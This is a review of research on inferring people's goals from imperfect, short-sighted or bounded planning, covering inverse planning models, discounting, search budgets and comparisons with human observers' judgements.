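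After each move, the program uses the letters stacked so far to propose a few words that they could become, much as a phone completes a half-typed word. If the latest stack doesn't look like part of a word, the program allows for the possibility that the agent moved the block to reach another one underneath. It then simulates a bounded planner for each new word from the beginning, weights the word by how well the simulation explains all the moves so far, and resamples to keep the number of candidates small. As in rejuvenation, it corrects the weights for how likely it was to propose each word.

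Suppose someone has stacked "ink". The program may suggest "pink", which looks likely from the letters alone. But if the person then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes harder to spell. A planner with that goal would hardly ever do this, so the program drops the word.

With ten hypotheses, the program gave the true word a probability of 18% on average. This is low partly because there were many possible words and the average includes guesses made after only a few moves. Completing the most recent stack without inverse planning gave about 14%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the program was about as accurate as an observer that considered every word, with far less computation. Accuracy also depended on the quality of the suggestions. With two hypotheses, it fell from about 15% to 12% when the program completed a random stack instead of the latest one.

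This version keeps Boltzmann choice and limited search, which is set at 100 steps per update. With the new suggestions, the true goal also has repeated chances to enter the sample, so the program is less likely to lose it for good than SIPS without rejuvenation.

### Inferring tasks for robots

In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, robots learn goals as complicated as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order" from one to three demonstrations. A language model that can interpret images takes the demonstrations as input and generates short programs, each describing a task the person might have been doing. A robot planner then scores these programs, and the language model uses the scores to write better ones.

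The scoring applies the Boltzmann formula to both kinds of mistake the model allows, in strategy and in movement. The planner's limited computing time only makes the scores less exact. The model returns to Boltzmann choice because it doesn't assume that the demonstrator ran out of time to think.

Unusually, this model scores a strategy on all the ways of carrying it out, not just the best one. A strategy that works only with one perfect movement therefore scores worse than one with many good options. This means the model accounts for how hard a strategy is to execute, which the ordinary Boltzmann model ignores, but it still doesn't account for how hard the strategy is to think of.

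The system also requires every demonstration to achieve the task. If someone tried to put a mug on a coaster and dropped it, the description "put the mug on the coaster" would get a likelihood of zero. This may be acceptable for a robot that learns from deliberate demonstrations, but it means the system can't learn from failures as SIPS can.

The researchers tested the system on 35 simulated tasks that involved moving shapes around a table. For the 25 mainly spatial tasks, a robot that had seen three demonstrations succeeded in 59% of new scenes, compared with 22% when the language model worked without the planner's scores. For the other ten tasks, which also involved counting or conditions, the success rates were 24% and 14%. On a real robot arm with four tasks, the system identified the right task 75% of the time from a single demonstration. After three demonstrations, its plans for new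 scenes were correct 57% of the time, compared with 10% without the scores. These comparisons show that checking guesses with a planner is very useful, but they don't show that the two Boltzmann formulas are the best way to do it.

### Language models in place of the planner

Some recent systems use a language model instead of a planner to estimate how probable an action would be if the person had a certain goal and certain beliefs. They then use Bayes' rule to combine the estimates. This lets them handle situations described in ordinary language, even when nobody has written down the states and actions.

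*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tested this approach on a scenario in which a person passes an open Chinese restaurant on the way to a Japanese one, finds the Japanese one closed and turns back to eat Chinese food. GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, generated 20 possible explanations and estimated how likely each step would be under each of them. The combined system assigned a 48% probability to the correct explanation, that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o assigned this explanation 1% when it judged the explanations directly, and 12% when it was asked to reason step by step.

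The route looks much like the walk to the locked door and back, but the person made no planning error, because they couldn't see that the restaurant was closed until they got close. The language model's prompts included what the person could see from each room, so the system could explain the detour without modelling limited search.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, had the language model choose the structure of the explanation as well. The program starts with as few hidden factors as possible, such as a belief, and adds others or looks further back in time until its confidence in the answer is high enough. In one story, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them unnoticed, and the florist starts arranging them. The program first uses only what the florist might have seen, and assigns a 50% probability to the florist knowing about the damage. It then adds the florist's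 goal and actions, which help because the florist would use the roses for a bouquet only if they thought the roses were fresh.

Across five sets of test questions about what people think and want, *AutoToM* answered 81% correctly, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone. Models whose structure the researchers specified by hand scored 83%. One weakness is that the program stops once it is confident in an answer, and a bad explanation can also make it confident.

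*AutoToM* has no search budget and no β. It accounts for human error only through what its language model has learned about how people behave. That could include short-sighted planning, since people often write about it, but nobody can inspect or adjust the assumption as they could with η. The same is true of the restaurant system.

In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the probabilities themselves. They trained a small language model to predict the actions of simulated people looking for things in an apartment. They then used the difference between this model's predictions and those of a copy without this training to adjust the predictions of a much larger model, with up to 405 billion parameters. The system answered 81% of questions about similar videos correctly, compared with 93% for humans, and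 the paper reports a 4.6% improvement over the best earlier method. Without the training, the largest model scored 69% in the same Bayesian framework. Like the restaurant system and *AutoToM*, the system uses neither an explicit search limit nor the Boltzmann formula for choosing actions. However, the training and test videos came from the same simulator, so the gain partly reflects practice on the kind of agent used in the test.

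## Estimating how far ahead an agent plans

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the search budget in SIPS by hand, and SIPS became less accurate in the maze when the agents searched less than it assumed. An observer can instead estimate the budget from behaviour by finding the value that makes the agent's actions most probable. Researchers usually test such models by how well they predict an agent's next action, so most of the evidence here is about which model best describes agents, not which one infers their goals.

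### Short-sighted agents and tempted ones

*Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*, a 2015 workshop paper by Evans and colleagues, was an early attempt to infer what short-sighted agents want. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, it covered two kinds of greedy or myopic agent and agents that plan by simulating a random sample of possible futures. All of them behave differently from an optimal agent in simple everyday situations, so an observer that assumes optimal planning misjudges what they want.

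The 2016 paper with the doughnut shop and the vegetarian café is about a different failing. Evans and colleagues model diners who can see where each route leads but change their minds as a reward gets closer. These diners discount future rewards hyperbolically:

Value now = reward ÷ (1 + k × delay)

Suppose k is 1 and the delay is in days. $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. If the same payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the agent prefers the $110. On day 30, it switches to the $100. The constant-factor discounting in earlier sections never causes this reversal, because bringing both rewards a day closer raises their values in the same proportion.

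Two diners in the paper, Alice and Beth, both prefer the café to doughnuts. Alice doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, so she takes the shortest road to the café, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes into the shop. Beth foresees that she would be tempted too, so she takes a longer road that avoids it. An observer who knew nothing about temptation would judge both routes inefficient.

The program infers the diner's preferences, beliefs, discounting and Boltzmann noise together. From Alice's walk, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is unaware of her own inconsistency. If she is unaware of it, she must value the café more than doughnuts, because she set off towards it, but not much more, because she didn't walk past the doughnut shop.

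The evidence for this model comes from how people interpreted the diners' choices, not from the behaviour of real diners. After seeing the diner choose the café twice, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation for a walk like Alice's, and avoiding temptation as the best for one like Beth's. Other participants, who hadn't seen that history, more often suggested a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that a closer doughnut shop was open. In a third experiment, 50 people saw the diner choose doughnuts twice and the café once, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with their model, but the margin of error was 7 points, so an even split is also plausible.

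They also give a reason not to rely on prediction alone. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit is easy to predict, but a model could predict every cigarette correctly and still be wrong about what the person values.

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans and three other researchers, separates cognitive bounds from cognitive biases. Bounds are limits of time and memory that apply to any agent, including a robot. Biases are errors specific to people. A limited search is therefore a bound and giving in to the temptation of a doughnut is a bias, but either can lead a person to the same shop.

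### Horizon, discounting and budget

An agent might settle for something nearby because it has a short planning horizon, discounts the future heavily, or has a small search budget. These explanations are easy to confuse, but they predict different mistakes.

Suppose a hungry walker stands at a junction. A snack bar worth 4 is two steps to the left, and a restaurant worth 10 is six steps to the right. Walking costs nothing. The road to the right forks in two at every corner, and only one of the resulting streets leads to the restaurant.

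The first walker has a horizon of five steps and ignores anything further away. The second knows about both places but multiplies a reward by 0.7 for each step of delay, so the snack is worth 1.96 and the restaurant 1.18. The third examines 15 places before setting off, nearest first. Because of all the forks, the restaurant is at best the 34th place on its list. All three go to the snack bar, but they respond differently when the situation changes:

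| Situation | Horizon of 5 steps | Discount factor of 0.7 | Budget of 15 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Snack bar | Snack bar | Snack bar |
| Restaurant worth 30 | Snack bar | Restaurant | Snack bar |
| Restaurant five steps away | Restaurant | Snack bar | Snack bar |
| No side streets | Snack bar | Snack bar | Restaurant |

A large enough reward always attracts the walker who discounts, but no reward attracts the others if they haven't found it. Removing the side streets helps only the walker with a limited budget, because the restaurant then becomes the eighth place on its list. An observer can't tell the three apart from one choice, but may be able to from choices in several different settings.

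Discounting also can't explain the detours and wasted keys in Doors, Keys and Gems. If an agent wants only one gem and discounts by a constant factor, the shortest route is best however impatient the agent is. Even an impatient agent would fetch the spare keys first if it knew the maze.

A fixed horizon can explain why an agent walks to a locked door, but it has trouble explaining why the agent comes back. In the earlier corridor, the gem is six squares to the right, with the door in the way, and the key is to the left. An agent that looks five steps ahead and heads for whichever square seems closest to the gem walks to the door and stays there, because every other square it can reach in five steps is further from the gem. The bounded planner with a budget of eight states turns round, because it runs out of states to examine near the door and so its search reaches the key. The same amount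 of search can therefore reach much further ahead in a corridor than in an open room.

Limited foresight can look like impatience. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models people who care about the future as much as the present but foresee it imprecisely. They give a distant reward less weight because it is harder to foresee accurately, so they appear to discount it. They even reverse their preferences, as Alice does.

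Gabaix and Laibson point out some differences an observer could look for. People with imperfect foresight should discount less when they have more experience or more time to think, and more when something distracts them. Because they don't have a problem with self-control, they should also have no wish to limit their own future choices, and so no reason to take Beth's longer road.

### The budget as a hidden variable

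Jacob and colleagues' latent inference budget model describes agents that put different amounts of effort into working out the value of each action. Before each action, an agent draws a search budget η, which is latent, meaning hidden from the observer. The agent searches until the budget runs out, then acts on what it has found. Each agent, or group of agents, has its own distribution of budgets.

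The observer never sees the budget, so it averages over all the possibilities:

P(action | state, reward) = the sum, over every possible η, of P(η) × P(action | state, reward, η)

It then looks for the reward and the distribution of budgets that together make the observed actions most probable.

Their example of the two stars shows how the sum affects the prediction. The agent prefers the orange star, but the path to it is hard to find. Suppose η is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and only a budget of 4 or 5 is enough to find the path. The agent steps towards the orange star 90% of the time if it finds the path, and towards the blue star 90% of the time if it doesn't. The probability of a step towards blue is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. It would be 10% in a maze where every budget is enough to find the path, even if the stars were just as valuable and just as far away.

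After seeing the agent move towards blue, the observer can raise the probability that the agent's budget was 3 or less from 60% to 93%, and doesn't have to conclude that the agent likes blue.

To average over budgets, the observer has to know what the agent would do with each one. Jacob and colleagues avoid most of the computation this would take by using anytime algorithms, which can stop at any moment and still give an answer. A search that goes 20 steps deep has already been through depths 1 to 19, so if the observer records the best action at each depth, one search gives all 20 answers for 20 units of work. Running a separate search for each budget would take 210 units.

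Unlike the agent in SIPS, this agent draws a new budget at every step and doesn't keep a plan. An observer can therefore recognise a habitually short-sighted agent from its typical budget, but can't explain five wrong steps by a single bad search.

### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested the budget model on three tasks. In the first, five simulated agents walked through mazes with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps ahead, respectively, and judged the squares they reached by a rough estimate that gave closer exits more weight. The budget model predicted 44% of their next moves correctly, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model with a fitted β. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while the fitted β was about the same for the 1-step and 20-step agents.

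The budget model had a large advantage because Jacob and colleagues generated the data from exactly the kind of agent it assumes. They describe this test as a check that the method works under ideal conditions. The Boltzmann score is also strangely low, since the agents had only four directions to choose from and random guessing would have been right at least 25% of the time. The Boltzmann model may have learned rewards that favoured the wrong directions, in which case the gap is weak evidence of how it would perform with better rewards.

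The second task used 948 games between real people, with nearly 47,000 rounds in total. In each round, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. Speakers sometimes call a purple patch "blue" because the listener might otherwise choose another patch that is a purer purple. The models had to infer the speaker's goal, which was the colour they meant. The budget in this task is the number of steps of reasoning about the other player, rather than steps in a plan.

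| How the model grouped the games | Budget model | Boltzmann model |
|---|---|---|
| By the players' skill | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| By difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% |

The first difference is about five rounds out of roughly 4,700 in the test set. In the second comparison, the budget model did worse than both the Boltzmann model and a model with no reasoning about the other player, which scored 83.3%. The budget model's estimates of the budget were more interesting than its predictions. According to these estimates, the weakest players described colours literally, and stronger ones sometimes considered what the listener would think.

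For chess, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores promising sequences of moves and revises its estimate of each move's value as it searches. They used a neural network trained on about six million human moves to guide the search and evaluate the resulting positions. The budget was the number of positions the search could add to its tree. They then fitted the distribution of budgets for different groups of players on a set of about 75,000 moves.

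Without any search, the network predicted 42.06% of moves. A search with a fixed budget of 100 predicted 43.64%, and fitting a budget for each range of player ratings raised this to 44.17%. The rival model, which used the same kind of search but adjusted the weight given to the network's suggestions relative to the search's own calculations, predicted 43.77%. The chess result therefore supports including search in the model, and slightly favours varying the search's length over varying this weight. It doesn't compare limited search with Boltzmann noise, because the rival was not a Boltzmann model.

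The inferred budgets rose with a player's rating, the opponent's rating, and the time available for each move, as one would expect if the model were measuring how much people think. But the effects of the two ratings are hard to separate because chess sites usually match players of similar strength. The model also used the same network to judge positions for everyone, so if stronger players judge positions better at a glance, the model can represent that only as a larger budget.

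### Planning depth and expertise

Psychologists have tried to measure planning more directly. In *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (2023), van Opheusden and colleagues studied a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row. The game is simple enough to model in detail, but hard enough that good players can benefit from looking further ahead. Their model searches a tree of possible moves, using a heuristic to judge positions and drop unpromising ones.

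They fitted the model to people's moves and then tested it against other data, including how long people took and where they looked. They found that planning depth increased with expertise, both in the laboratory and among players of a mobile version of the game. This makes it more believable that the rising budgets in chess partly reflect deeper search. However, the experts also remembered and reconstructed positions better, so depth is only part of what they gained.

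In *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources in Human Planning* (2022), Callaway and colleagues had participants use a mouse to reveal the rewards along branching paths before choosing one, much like the simulated agent of Dubey and colleagues. Each click showed what the person was considering, so the researchers didn't have to infer the whole search from the final choice. However, revealing rewards with a mouse may not be much like planning in one's head.

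People adapted their search to the problem, roughly as a planner would if it looked further only when the benefit justified it. No single search rule, such as always examining the most promising path first, described their behaviour in every setting. This counts against the bounded planner in SIPS, which uses the same search rule and the same distribution of search budgets everywhere. People also departed from the ideal strategy in systematic ways, so a model that assumed they searched optimally would be wrong too.

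### Routes in Google Maps

The Google Maps study mentioned at the start tested a finite horizon on a much larger scale. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) learned a reward for road segments on a network with 200 million states. In their method, receding horizon inverse planning, the simulated driver takes all possible routes into account and chooses with noise for the first H steps, then follows the best route to the destination.

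Older methods are special cases of this one. It becomes the step-level model of Ramachandran and Amir when H is 1, and the route-level model of Ziebart and colleagues when H is infinite. When H is 0, there is no noise and the driver follows the best route.

In Barnes and colleagues' model, the horizon H limits how long the noise lasts, not how far ahead the driver can see. Even with an H of 1, the driver knows the total reward of the best route all the way to the destination, so failing to look far enough ahead can never lead it into a dead end. An earlier receding-horizon method assumed that drivers got no reward beyond the horizon, which is closer to real short-sightedness.

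They compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched the whole route. These are the results for their most flexible kind of reward, with two simpler ways of choosing a route for comparison:

| Method | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Noise for one step (H = 1) | 49.9% | 55.5% |
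| Finite horizon | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Noise for the whole route (infinite H) | 50.1% | 54.9% |

The paper's headline improvements, 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers, are relative to the hand-tuned penalties and mostly show the benefit of learning the reward from data. The finite horizon added about 0.2 percentage points over the next-best method in each column. Barnes and colleagues call these gains statistically significant, but at a threshold of 0.122 instead of the usual 0.05. Changing the reward had a much larger effect. With noise for the whole route, replacing a simple weighted sum of road features with the most flexible reward raised accuracy for cars from 45.2% to 50.1%.

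A horizon of ten steps gave the best accuracy and trained 70% faster than an infinite horizon. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all the routes within some distance and approximate beyond it. The finite horizon might also fit better just because it is easier to train, since it avoids the instability that the infinite version showed in training when rewards were close to zero.

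The trips are also a poor test of human foresight. People made them while using the app's navigation, so a program had already planned a route for them. The researchers also removed trips with loops and unusually long trips. This is sensible for a company that wants to recommend good routes, but it would remove many of the detours that distinguish drivers who planned badly from those who planned well.

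### Foresight that changes with the situation

A person's planning depth can vary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, cites several laboratory studies that found this. Time pressure can make people plan less deeply, and a large loss can make them stop considering the steps that come after it. In one task with three stages of choices, a mixture of planning depths explained people's decisions better than any single depth.

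Kim and colleagues therefore let the planning depth depend on the state. They build on adversarial IRL, which trains a reward function and a simulated agent against each other. The reward function learns to give high reward to what people did and low reward to what the agent did. The agent learns to earn that reward, which makes it behave more like people. In the standard version, the agent adds up rewards over the whole future and chooses actions by the maximum-entropy rule.

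The new version trains several simulated agents on one shared reward. Each agent adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for the rewards after that. A separate network, the router, uses the current state to set how much weight each agent's choice gets. The researchers train the agents first, then fit the router to people's decisions.

They tested it on two games, each with five possible actions. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads without being hit, and the simulated agents looked 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway, and the simulated agents looked between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead. The researchers tested the models on road layouts and traffic scenarios that were not in the training data.

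The table shows how often each model's top choice matched the person's action. It also shows the geometric mean of the probabilities each model gave to the person's actions, calculated from the paper's average log scores.

| Model | Crossing: top choice | Crossing: typical probability | Highway: top choice | Highway: typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | Under 0.001% | 62.9% | 1% |
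| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 12% | 65.4% | 7% |
| Several depths, same mixture all episode | 61.7% | 19% | 67.5% | 18% |
| Several depths, mixture depends on the state | 64.7% | 21% | 71.8% | 22% |
| Copying people without learning a reward | 68.9% | 39% | 79.4% | 54% |

In top-choice accuracy, the new model beat a model with a single fixed planning depth by 3.7 and 6.4 percentage points, and the standard version by 9.8 and 8.9. Most of the gain over a fixed depth came from letting the mixture change with the state. The new model also behaved more like people when it played the crossing game itself. The standard agent stood still 15.5 percentage points less often than people did, and the new one reduced this gap to 4.9 points.

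The typical probabilities are less impressive. Giving each of the five actions a 20% chance would have done almost as well as the new model, and better than all the other models that learned a reward. Those models often put so much probability on the wrong action that they left very little for the right one, which sharply lowers a geometric mean. A mixture of several agents is less likely to do this, so it would score better on this measure even if the agents' different depths had nothing to do with human planning.

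The best predictor in both games was the program that copied people. On the highway, a hand-written rule based on the time left before a collision was right equally often. Neither models what the players wanted, so neither can be used to infer goals. But their scores show how much predictable behaviour the planning models still miss.

It is also unclear how much the inferred depth reflects foresight. Kim and colleagues prove that no constant discount factor can reproduce a cut-off after a fixed number of steps, because discounting makes distant rewards small but never zero. However, each of their agents also uses a learned estimate of what lies beyond the cut-off. If those estimates were perfect, the training would push every agent towards the same behaviour, whatever its depth. The agents differ because their estimates are imperfect, so "depth" partly describes how the researchers trained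 them.

Kim and colleagues compared the inferred planning depths with personality questionnaires. In the crossing game, more anxious people varied their depth less (correlation −0.30), but the correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after controlling for game scores. On the highway, more impulsive people increased their depth more when they were close to the car ahead (correlation 0.29, or 0.42 after controlling for scores).

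The highway result depends on a measure that changed considerably when the researchers retrained the model from a different random starting point. They describe the inferred depth as a proxy and suggest testing it by putting the same person under time pressure, which should reduce the inferred depth if it measures foresight.

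## Which model matches the goals human observers infer

Baker and colleagues proposed that people infer goals using a rough model of how others plan. Models in this tradition have matched human judgements closely, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. But most of them treated agents as nearly optimal, so an agent that plans badly is a harder test.

In such a test, researchers show people part of a route, ask how probable each goal is, and compare the average answer with a program's posterior. The usual measure is the correlation, r, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The percentages can differ even when the correlation is high. For example, if people's confidence that a given gem is the goal rises from 10% to 50% to 90% while the program's rises from 40% to 50% to 60%, r is exactly 1.

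### Turning back

In a pilot study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, eight people watched ten routes through Doors, Keys and Gems, six of them inefficient or failed, and judged the agent's goal every six steps. (The five people in the earlier accuracy table did a different task, solving mazes.) Across all ten routes, SIPS's inferences correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for the oracle Boltzmann observer's.

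The two programs differ most when an agent turns back. In the detour described earlier, an agent that wants the blue gem goes back for a key. People and SIPS both switched from yellow to blue when the agent turned round, but the Boltzmann observer still gave yellow a high probability while the agent was walking back. On this route, the correlation with people's judgements was 0.99 for SIPS and 0.80 for the Boltzmann observer.

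Under the Boltzmann observer model, those steps back could easily be noise. Suppose the yellow gem is five steps ahead, while the blue gem is 20 steps away if the agent turns back now and 22 if it takes another step forward first. With discounted rewards and a β of 5, the value used in these comparisons, the model gives a step back a probability of 36% if the agent wants yellow and 53% if it wants blue. One step back therefore raises the odds of blue by only about half. With a cost of 1 per step and a β of 1 instead, the probabilities would be 12% and 88%, and one step back would multiply the odds by seven.

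So the choice of reward may explain some of the gap between 0.51 and 0.89, but probably not all of it. In the forked corridor, it took as many steps back as forward to cancel what a Boltzmann observer had inferred on the way out, whatever its β. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did try to make the comparison fair by raising β from 1 to 5, because this brought the Boltzmann observer's answers closer to the human range.

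This is still a very small study, with only eight people's answers in the average, and the 0.99 comes from a handful of judgements on a single route. On a 30-step route, for example, a judgement every six steps gives five sets of three probabilities. Each set adds up to 1, so only ten of the fifteen numbers can vary freely. The comparison also left out plan recognition, which had been the most accurate observer on imperfect routes.

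### Wasted keys and misspelled words

Alanqary and colleagues ran two larger experiments with their model of agents that can confuse their goals, plan badly or slip. In the first, they analysed the judgements of 18 people who watched 16 routes through the maze. The full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with these judgements. On one route, the agent used its only key on the first of two doors blocking the red gem. People named the red gem as the agent's goal as soon as the door opened, although the agent could no longer reach it.

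A plan-level Boltzmann observer would have ruled out the red gem at that moment, so people can't be inferring goals this way. A step-level observer can keep red as a possibility, but no setting made red clearly the most likely goal in the earlier one-key example.

In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks and judged which word it was spelling. The full model's correlation with their judgments was 0.86.

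The researchers also compared people's judgements with a Boltzmann observer and with versions of their own model that left out one kind of mistake. The full model matched people best overall, but models with noise only in the actions did slightly better when the agent had only slipped. In the block puzzle, the Boltzmann observer also did well when the planning error was short.

The models are hard to separate on short errors, probably because a bad plan that lasts one or two moves looks just like a slip. In the earlier worked examples, the two models' inferences were similar after a single stray step but very different after a five-step detour. The full model may do worse on slips because it still assigns some probability to confused goals and bad plans when a slip is enough to explain the error.

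The bounded planner's advantage therefore depends on which routes the researchers choose. Long detours and wasted keys favour it strongly, while brief mistakes hardly distinguish the models. Both research groups included routes designed to show mistakes. These routes are good for telling the models apart, but we can't use them to judge how well either model would match the goals people infer from ordinary behaviour.

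Alanqary and colleagues also tuned their models to the same human judgements they then used to compare them. They did this for the Boltzmann observer too, but it has only β to adjust, whereas the full model has settings for search, slips and confused goals. These extra settings make it easier for the full model to fit the quirks of a small sample. The same search budget and slip rate worked best in both puzzles, which makes this somewhat less of a concern.

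*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) shows that researchers can avoid this problem. Its model uses SIPS with settings the researchers chose in advance, kept the same in all four experiments and never fitted to human behaviour. The observer has to work out which wizard holds an amulet, so the study doesn't replicate the maze results.

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) includes a preregistered test of goal inference, for which the researchers recorded their plans in advance, though it isn't a replication either. Participants saw an action on a set of building blocks and judged which of two structures the agent wanted to make. The paper's planning model matched their ratings significantly better than the alternatives, including a standard robot planner and a model based on simple rules. However, participants couldn't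 see an agent follow a bad plan and then turn back in a single action, and that is the behaviour on which limited search and Boltzmann noise differ most.

### Goals that were never reachable

In the maze, the agent's own mistake put the red gem out of reach. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) studied goals that were impossible from the start. It used Sokoban, a game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box can get stuck. The study recruited 100 people and excluded five.

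The participants first tried to solve 23 puzzles, nine of them impossible. They then saw the same maps with two possible destinations for the box, and rated how confident they were about which destination another player was aiming for. They saw no moves in some trials, and in others saw two forced moves followed by a third, which was the player's first real choice.

Before any moves, people slightly preferred goals that the player could reach, giving them 59% on average when the other goal was impossible. Difficulty seems to explain this better than impossibility itself. On maps with one easy goal, people favoured it about equally whether the other goal was hard or impossible. Zhang and colleagues describe this preference with a simple formula:

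P(goal A) = difficulty of B ÷ (difficulty of A + difficulty of B)

The difficulty of a goal is 5 plus the number of moves in its shortest solution, and an impossible goal counts as needing 26 moves. If A takes five moves and B is impossible, their difficulties are 10 and 31, so A gets a probability of 76%. The formula's predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.91. This result also matters for the maze studies, because the programs there gave every gem the same starting probability, and people may not have.

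Once people saw an informative move, it affected their judgements far more than whether the goal was possible. On the maps designed to test this, they began with 56% confidence in the reachable goal. This rose to 81% after one deliberate move towards it and fell to 24% after one towards the impossible goal, which left the impossible goal at 76%. Adding solvability to a statistical model of these answers didn't improve the model.

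Zhang and colleagues then compared several programs with the human answers. One simulated a player that plans a limited distance ahead, moves, and then plans again. It matched the human answers far better than the plan-recognition method of Ramírez and Geffner, which compares the costs of complete plans. It also did at least as well as a program based on the participants' own moves in the first part of the experiment. This suggests that observers expect others to plan as they go, as most of the participants had done. On impossible puzzles, participants took about 15 steps on average before giving up.

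Plan recognition was almost certain to do worse in this comparison, because it always ranks a possible goal above an impossible one, and on two of the three kinds of map the researchers had deliberately made the moves uninformative for it. They didn't test a step-level Boltzmann observer that gives dead ends a finite penalty. The participants also had good reason to think that a player might pursue an impossible goal, because they had just pursued impossible goals themselves and saw nine extra trials in which the player declared the puzzle impossible.

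An inefficient movement can also make a goal easier to recognise. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* describes experiments by Berkovitz in which people often identified a goal quickly and correctly from movements that were far from optimal, and took longer with optimal ones.

Both families of models can allow for this. Suppose two cups are five squares ahead of a robot, one two squares to the left and the other two squares to the right. If the robot goes straight ahead, its route is efficient for either cup, so the observer learns nothing. If it first goes three squares left, it wastes two steps on the way to the left cup but would waste six on the way to the right one. With a β of 1, a plan-level Boltzmann observer would be 98% sure that the left cup is the goal. The inference depends on the difference in waste between the goals, so an exaggerated movement can be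 more informative than an efficient one.

### Guessing from hundreds of words

Most of these experiments gave people a short list of goals. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked 100 people to guess the word an agent was spelling with blocks, without giving them a list. Each person saw eight of the 16 scenarios and could add or remove guesses whenever the animation paused. Correct guesses earned a bonus, which was smaller if the person had listed more words.

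Correlation is a poor measure for this task because almost every possible word has a probability near zero. Suppose one observer thinks the word is equally likely to be "take" or "make", and another thinks it is equally likely to be "take" or "fake". If those are the only three words, the correlation between the observers is −0.5. Adding 97 words to which both give zero probability raises the correlation to 0.49, though the observers disagree just as much as before.

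The researchers therefore used a different measure of overlap. For each word, it takes the smaller of the two probabilities and the larger one, then divides the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones. The overlap in the example is 0.33, whether there are three words or 100. These are the results for the programs, with a comparison between random halves of the participants:

| Compared with people's guesses | Overlap |
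|---|---|
| Suggested words, checked by inverse planning | 0.33–0.36 |
| Inverse planning over every possible word | 0.31 |
| Suggested words without planning | 0.30–0.32 |
| Other people | 0.44 |

The differences between the programs are small, and people didn't agree very closely with one another. The best evidence that people think about the agent's plan comes from scenarios in which the letters alone are misleading. In one, the agent puts an M on top of an F. An agent spelling "make" would have kept the M free, and one spelling "fake" would have kept the F free, so "take" becomes more likely. People and both inverse planning programs drew this conclusion, but the program that only completed partial words didn't.

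However, this study offers little evidence that people were assuming limited foresight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried search budgets from 5 to 500 and found that larger budgets matched people's guesses better, though they chose 100 to keep the running time reasonable. As the budget grows, their model becomes more like an ordinary Boltzmann agent, so people seem to have assumed that this agent could plan well. The scenarios gave them little reason to think otherwise, since even those designed to mislead observers used moves that turned out to be useful.

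An average can hide how much people differ. If half the observers are certain of "atom" and the other half are certain of "custom", the average is the same as if everyone were undecided between the two. The researchers also compared the variation between people with the variation between repeated runs of their program, and the match was closest when the program kept only two hypotheses. Exact inference gives the same answer every time, so it can't explain this variation. People also seemed to hold on to misleading early guesses more than the program did when it kept many hypotheses.

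Some of that persistence may have come from people not following the instructions. The researchers discarded 175 of the 800 responses, 36 because the person never updated their guesses and 139 because the person added words but never removed any. A few of those people may have thought their old guesses were still plausible, though.

### What a pause reveals

The Boltzmann model gives an agent no reason to pause, but a bounded planner has to search, which should take longer when the search is longer. Observers who expect others to plan should therefore learn something from hesitation. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a security guard sees someone stop for a long time outside a locked conference room. The guard might infer that the person wanted to go in, whereas someone who walked straight past was probably going to the lounge.

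The simplest studies of hesitation involve a choice between two things and no planning. In *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021) showed people videos of someone choosing an item from one of two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. The 415 participants in the analysis inferred a weaker preference when the choice took longer. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 50 (a strong one), their ratings fell by about 2.9 points for each extra second.

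A second experiment, with 478 people, tested whether observers could use how long someone took to choose to predict a new choice. Suppose a friend instantly chooses a film over a hike, but hesitates before choosing a film over a museum. You can't tell from the choices alone whether the friend would prefer the museum or the hike, but the hesitation suggests the museum. People made this inference, though cautiously, giving the expected choice an average rating of 58 on a scale where 50 meant no idea and 100 meant very likely. When the earlier choices alone settled the question, the ratings were 72 and 75.

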